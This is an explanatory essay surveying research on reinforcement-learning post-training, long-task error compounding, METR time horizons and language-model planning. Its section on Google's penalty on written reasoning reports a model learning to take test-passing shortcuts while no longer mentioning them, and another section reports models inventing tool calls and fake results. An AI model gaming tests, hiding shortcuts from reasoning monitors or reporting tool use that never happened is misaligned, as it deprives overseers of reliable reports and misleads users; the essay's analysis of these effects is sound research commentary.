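Outsiders rarely know what an ordinary language model's pretraining text contained, so they can't tell whether a skill is new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented puzzle. The model learned to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" turns into "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps. RLVR then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder puzzles one step at a time.

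On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the puzzles in 1,024 tries, while the trained model solved some within 16 tries. It did so by learning valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The shortcuts started to become more common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. A simpler method, which copied successful attempts and ignored failures, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also copied the invalid steps in some successful attempts, whereas GRPO made steps less likely if they were common in failed attempts.

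The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 tries. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 tries. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required in seven of nine cases.

This experiment is the best evidence that RLVR can build procedures that the base model practically never produces. However, the result depends partly on the token limit. The base model had already learned every rule, and with more tokens it might have solved the same puzzles the long way. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new, shorter method, but not that it can learn to solve problems it previously could not solve at any length.

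Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, instead analyzed a trained model. RLVR had roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 120 AIME problems. The researchers had the base model write the solutions but changed some of its tokens.

| What wrote the solution | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
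| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their first choices differed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The base and trained models' top choices differed for only about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average solution, yet using the trained model's choices for those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Each substitution changes the text from which the base model continues, so a few can redirect the whole solution. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it made its performance worse. RLVR seems to have taught the model where to stop and check, along with many less visible choices of wording.

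Zhang and colleagues also made the base model favour the solutions it already considered most probable, which brought no consistent gain on AIME. So RLVR does more than strengthen a model's existing preferences, because it strengthens whichever solutions pass the check. But the trained model's advantage over the base model disappeared at 256 tries (61.4% against 61.6%), as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture of the two models reached 67.5%, which suggests that a model can make the useful choices without losing variety. Zhang and colleagues say this does not prove that new reasoning paths exist.

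### How far the result depends on the experiment

The two sides are partly describing the same change, one at the level of single steps and the other at the level of whole problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument and concludes that RLVR creates new abilities by improving the simple skills that they combine.

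The base model must already have skills for reinforcement learning to combine. When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the model had seen shortening steps in long chains; the same share of shortening steps scattered through the data was not enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that RLVR sharpens skills on tasks a model can already do and may produce new skills on tasks just beyond its ability.

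The results also depend on the task. A base model has many ways to solve contest problems that resemble its pretraining text, but few ways to solve an invented puzzle. The models in these experiments also had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. The results are therefore better evidence of how RLVR works than of how much it can improve the largest models.

### Tasks without a check

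Many supporters of scaling expect reasoning skills to carry over to work that no program can grade. These experiments provide little evidence on this, partly because pass@k can only be measured when answers can be checked. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes that, for other tasks, models learn from examples of good work.

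Gains from RLVR do not always carry over, even between tasks whose answers can be checked. Wen and colleagues tested a model trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems and answers in freer forms. The circuit experiment is more encouraging, but the new shortcut closely resembled the trained ones. To find out whether RLVR improves legal arguments or business plans, researchers would need experts to grade work from models before and after training, without knowing which model wrote it.

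### Reasoning training and invented tools

Models can carry habits over to new tasks even when their skills do not transfer. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when a request requires a tool they do not have. The test covers 296 tools, each in two situations, one where the model has no tools and one where it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B instead pretended to use a missing restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

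The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on tasks that require tools, and tried two remedies.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Invented tool use, no tools | Invented or wrong tool use, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
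| Same, further trained to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model invented tool use more often as its performance improved during training. This also happened when the researchers trained it only on school mathematics, with no tools involved, so it was not just overusing a habit from the tool tasks. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

Yin and colleagues attribute the rise in invented tool use more to thinking than to reinforcement learning. Training with thinking also improved the model much more, which complicates the comparison. Even so, for each 0.01 gained on the tool tasks, invented tool use when no tools were available rose by about 2.4 percentage points in training with thinking, compared with 1.1 points in training without it.

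Telling the model not to invent tools barely helped. The further training taught the model to prefer the honest response in each pair. It removed about three-fifths of the increase in invented tools in the test without tools, but also about half of the gain on the tool tasks. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but two remedies tested on one small model are not enough to show that. The training tasks came with the tools needed to solve them, and the mathematics problems all had answers, so neither trained the model to report that it could not do a task. A natural next test would add impossible tasks and reward the model for declining them, much as *TruthRL* did with factual questions.

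Larger models show the same effect at much lower rates. Without tools, the ordinary version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 invented tool use in 1.0% of cases, and the thinking version did so in 4.4%. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models, the figures were 10.8% and 17.6%.

### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. Developers often find these shortcuts by reading the model's written reasoning, which may describe them openly. Developers may be tempted to penalise such reasoning, and in one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

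*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

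In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the other model stopped mentioning them, though the run was small and was not used to train a production model. The penalty made the problem harder to detect without removing it. Written reasoning is not fully reliable even without such a penalty. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that readers can rely on it only if it contains the steps that matter and actually leads to the answer, and that rewarding right answers guarantees neither.

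## Whether errors pile up in long tasks

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a ten-step problem only 35% of the time, and agents now work through hundreds or thousands of steps. In March 2023 Yann LeCun made this a general objection to language models in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. If each token has even a small chance of making the answer wrong, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

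### What a small error rate does to a long task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use assumptions like LeCun's to work out how long a task a model can finish. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. It then completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that it completes half the time:

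n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A model with 99% accuracy per step would therefore do very well on most benchmarks but fail a 100-step task more often than not. By the same formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. However, a task ten times as long still requires an error rate ten times as low, and Coveney and Succi consider such reductions too expensive to achieve by scaling alone.

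Both assumptions are doubtful. Errors may cluster. Suppose nine attempts in ten go perfectly and the tenth gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Average accuracy per step is still 99%, but at least 90% of attempts complete 100 steps, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Agents may also correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so on average it gets ten times as far before a mistake goes unrepaired. But if errors become more frequent as the task goes on, the formula overestimates the success rate.

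### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published results that seemed to support LeCun's view. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
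| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 with the non-thinking DeepSeek-V3. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did about as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to near zero. As the thinking models approached that point, they also began to use fewer tokens for thinking, although they had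 plenty left. In Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that a model can fail the test because it can't write out the full solution, even if its reasoning is sound. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, the solution would need more than 160,000 tokens, so no model could have written it out within the limit. Some river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across under these rules and the test included six pairs and more. The reply adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

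In the revised paper, from November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They call the latter "less suitable" for testing planning, but those puzzles are impossible to solve. The main result still holds. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves and easily fit within the limit, and at only three pairs in River Crossing. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023. They also checked whether random choice among likely tokens caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the randomness off and at nine with it on.

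Early failure shows that the models did not run out of space, but not that they were unable to reason. Even a model with 99% accuracy per move would make its first mistake within 69 moves half the time. But a constant error rate does not fit the results. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 98% of the time, the same error rate would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle about 85% of the time. Its accuracy there was close to zero, so something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable.

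Length alone doesn't explain the results either, since Claude could make 31 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The drop in thinking may come from token limits rather than failed reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeats the Hanoi test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes that a model gives up when a full solution looks too long for its limit.

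These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can carry out much longer procedures. In 2026, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 29,500 intermediate theorems, though a proof checker caught Claude's mistakes along the way.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study had the right method, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it out. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

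When they answered without thinking first, almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most 95.5% per turn, which is lower than its accuracy on the first turn, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

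A model could become less accurate during a long task because of the length of the input or because its own earlier mistakes mislead it. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the more often they got turn 100 wrong, and making the model larger did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

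Self-conditioning harms performance only in tasks where the agent can recover from its first mistake, because it makes the agent less reliable just when it has an error to repair. If the first mistake is fatal, later ones don't change the outcome. In the market-launch example, an agent that had misread one import cost would be more likely to get the next figure wrong too.

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' earlier errors no longer made them less accurate. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. For models that did not think, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their own work solved only part of the problem.

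Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers. The table shows the longest sums that thinking models got right at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per step implied by the compounding formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
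| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test of single steps, all four would have scored above 99.8%. This is good evidence that thinking acts on a cause of failure in long tasks, at least for this kind of procedure. Adding numbers is an unusually easy case, though, because a model can split a long sum into parts and combine them at the end, and most projects are harder to divide. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a website.

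### When someone else's error is in the input

An agent's input also contains errors from other sources, such as search results and other agents. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle these errors by adding either a truthful passage or one with a single planted falsehood to 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false passages than with the truthful ones.

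| Model | Accuracy with true context | Accuracy with false context | Drop in points | Drop relative to starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

The researchers call this a "strong-model trap" because stronger models generally lost more points. This is partly because a model with more right answers has more to lose. The two Qwen2.5 models lost almost the same proportion of their right answers. But in the Qwen3 family, the larger model lost a much larger proportion, so higher starting scores don't fully explain the pattern.

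Larger models also challenged the falsehood more often. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly corrected it in 26% of its responses, compared with 8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. But GPT-5.2 corrected it in under 4%. Its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, which leaves little room for checking a premise. No model in the test averaged more than about 415 tokens, so none wrote much before answering, and the results don't contradict the finding that thinking protects against earlier errors.

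A planted falsehood also differs from a model's own mistake. Passages that misstated the conditions of the problem did the most damage, and a model may be unable to tell that a stated condition is false. References to outdated scientific theories, which a model can recognise from its training, barely mattered.

### Correcting errors by voting

Developers can lower the error rate of a long task by asking the model for each step several times, without improving the model itself. In one scheme, the system keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the votes are independent and each is right with probability p, the worst case is that all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

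Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, because all the other votes cancel out. Every winning sequence has a partner of this kind, so

error per step = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With 99% accuracy per vote, p/(1 − p) is 99, and each extra vote of required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer.

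| Required lead k | Errors per step | Average votes per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 | 69 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | 6,800 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 673,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 67 million | 99% |

The last column is the number of moves in a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed that puzzle without a mistake in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, with a required lead of three. The model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100, so a lead of three was enough.

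Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the new position. The system threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the model made far more mistakes once its answers grew long. Each call left out the earlier history, so earlier text could not mislead the model. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. That suggests the Apple models struggled more with the long record of their own work than with the larger puzzle, although the two groups tested different models.

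Voting works only if the model makes its errors at different places each time. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. But if the model prefers a wrong answer at some step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 16% when it needs a lead of four. One such step in a million would probably ruin the whole run. In the full puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

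The amount of work between votes also matters. If a model with 99% accuracy per step took 1,000 steps before each vote, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would take a very long time to get matching answers. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on finished sums helped only marginally.

So someone must be able to divide the task in advance into small steps whose results the system can compare or check. A short description of the current state must contain everything the next step needs. In the market launch, agents could vote on the import cost in a document, which has one right figure, but they could not usefully vote on the next paragraph of the marketing plan, where ten good answers might all differ. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy for the puzzle, which they acknowledge an ordinary program can solve. Their result shows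 that unreliable steps need not make a long procedure unreliable, but it doesn't show how to divide up a project that nobody has done before.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by comparing agents with people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means an agent should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may finish much sooner. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take human experts.

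GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was too low.

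If errors occurred at a constant rate, a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability would shrink to about ten minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But its results don't look much like a constant error rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have spread the failures more evenly. The agent evidently fails many long tasks because they contain something it can't do, and more care or more voting wouldn't fix that.

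Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising an AI system's time horizon tenfold from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours.

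The newest figures are the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its abilities, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than older ones', which lowered some horizons by up to 20%. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

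The trend in time horizons is more solid than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

By June, METR's tests could no longer set an upper limit on models' abilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. It still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos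 5.2 was another substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because each has clear instructions and an automatic score. They differ sharply from the Tower of Hanoi, since METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that the agent can understand only if it remembers its earlier attempts. An agent that discarded its history after every step could not do this, so the method behind the million-step run does not directly apply.

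In November METR updated its measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task with so few steps that small errors adding up are unlikely to explain the result.

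## Whether models can plan

Meyerson and colleagues gave their model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, so it had to carry out a plan but not find one, which is a separate ability. Computer scientists were studying how to find plans long before language models existed. Their field, called classical planning, has exact definitions, programs that search for plans and programs that check them.

### What counts as a plan

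A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. The initial state is a list of the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when it happens and the goal is true at the end. Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

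The standard example is Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves one block at a time.

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, nothing is on y |
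| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A plausible plan takes the two parts of the goal in order: pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B, stack it on C. It fails at the first action, because C is on A. Moving C to the table first repairs that step, but the plan then fails when the hand tries to pick up B, which now has A on top of it. A plan that works has to deal with the second part of the goal first:

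unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

Each action in the failed plan looks sensible by itself, but achieving one part of the goal gets in the way of the other. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), several papers that credited language models with planning used tasks where such conflicts don't matter, or relied on a person who kept prompting until the plan looked acceptable.

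### Why no fixed amount of computation is enough

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million. A set of n facts that can each be true or false allows up to 2ⁿ states, and a planner may have to search a large share of them. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

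Some plans are also too long for a model to write out, like those for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles in Apple's study. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a limit on tokens also limits how far it can search, even when it reasons before answering. But any program that has to stop after a fixed time has a similar limit, so this isn't a weakness of language models in particular.

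Many planning problems are easy. In Blocksworld, a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Only finding the shortest plan is hard. A model that solves large Blocksworld problems may therefore have learned one good method and applied it carefully, which is useful but much narrower than a general ability to plan.

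### From PlanBench to the frontier models

*PlanBench* (2022), from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group, turned such problems into a benchmark for language models. GPT-4 did better than the older InstructGPT-3 but still fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests. The group also used a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of all actions and facts with uninformative ones. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of names. Some early language models solved none of the disguised tasks, which suggested that they had relied on familiar text about blocks. The group stated its conclusion in the title of a later paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024).

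That conclusion is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains, and a later version adds models from 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers repeated the tests with every name replaced by a random string.

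| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
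| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. With one attempt per task, luck affects the results. Gemini solved four *more* package-delivery tasks when the names used in them were random. The totals also hide large differences between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best classical planner solved 34.

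This test counted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Classical planners also typically need only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

### What renaming tests

Renaming changes neither the possible actions nor the shortest plan, so any loss of accuracy shows how much a model depends on familiar words. A name like "stack" hints at what the action does, and it may also help the model draw on solved examples in its training text.

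In its thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure even with random names, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of their tasks, compared with 141 under normal names. Recalling a known puzzle therefore can't explain most of its success. For this model, the gap in tasks solved between normal and random names has nearly closed, but it needed many more thinking tokens with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

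The gap can still be wide for systems with less room to think. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the facts in Blocksworld while limiting the model's output to 2,048 tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every fact had a new name. As more facts were renamed, the model wrote more malformed and impossible actions, though it never declined a task. This is poor evidence about the strongest models, but it fits the Gemini result. If a model needs extra thinking to make up for the loss of familiar words, a tight output limit should make its plans worse.

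Thinking may not improve every part of planning equally. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions and found that the pattern of correct answers fitted two separate abilities. One is judging single actions, for example whether their preconditions hold. The other is judging which states are reachable and which facts must come true in every plan. In the three-block problem, every plan has to clear A at some point.

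Their statistical model multiplies the chances of success on the two abilities. A language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the first would raise this only to 20%. Larger models and longer thinking improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Seven of the eight models that could properly use files to track a systematic search were no more accurate overall with the files than with thinking alone.

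The evidence for two abilities is modest. Predictions that assumed two were right for 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for predictions that assumed one. The finding is also compatible with Gemini's success, because a model can show that a goal is reachable by finding a valid plan, without being able to tell which goals are unreachable. An agent that can't recognize unreachable goals might do well on most tasks but waste a lot of time on impossible ones.

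### Adding a checker or a planner

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a program only has to step through the actions and test each precondition. Kambhampati's group built the LLM-Modulo framework on this difference. The model proposes a plan, and a checker simulates it. If an action fails, the checker reports the error, such as "cannot pick up A, because C is on it", and the model tries again. The checker has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan. The loop therefore never returns an invalid plan, though it may return no plan.

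In the three-block problem, the first error message is enough to make the model move C out of the way. The second is that A is on B, and a model that simply lifts A off again is back where it was. Neither message shows that the model is tackling the two parts of the goal in the wrong order. A checker's feedback therefore corrects a careless step directly, but a model with a bad strategy has to infer what the errors have in common.

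The model can also describe the problem in PDDL, or write a program for it, and leave the search to a classical planner.

| Approach | What searches for the plan | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | The model | The plan is invalid and nobody notices |
| LLM-Modulo | The model, with error reports | The model never reaches a valid plan |
| Model writes the problem for a planner | The planner | The description is wrong, or the search takes too long |

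If the description is wrong, a checker that uses it will miss the error too. Suppose the model omits the rule that a block must have nothing on it before the hand can pick it up. The planner can then return the plausible four-action plan, and the checker will accept it, even though the plan leaves A on B, B on C and C on A.

Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that models and planners complement each other, although the researchers did not test a feedback loop or let models call a planner. One could run both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on every task and keep whichever plan passes the check. Taking the better of the two in each domain gives at least 279 solved tasks out of 360, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. Sending each task to only one of them would take less computation but requires predicting which will succeed. Debnath and colleagues found that an old planning formula ranks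 tasks well by the length of their shortest plan. But in deciding which tasks to send to a language model, records of that model's own successes and failures mattered more than the choice of difficulty measure.

### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the researchers tell the model the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of simple video games in which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, withholds them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a few keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. The player has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what the keys do and how to win, and then plan a route to the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

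The score rewards players for needing few actions. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

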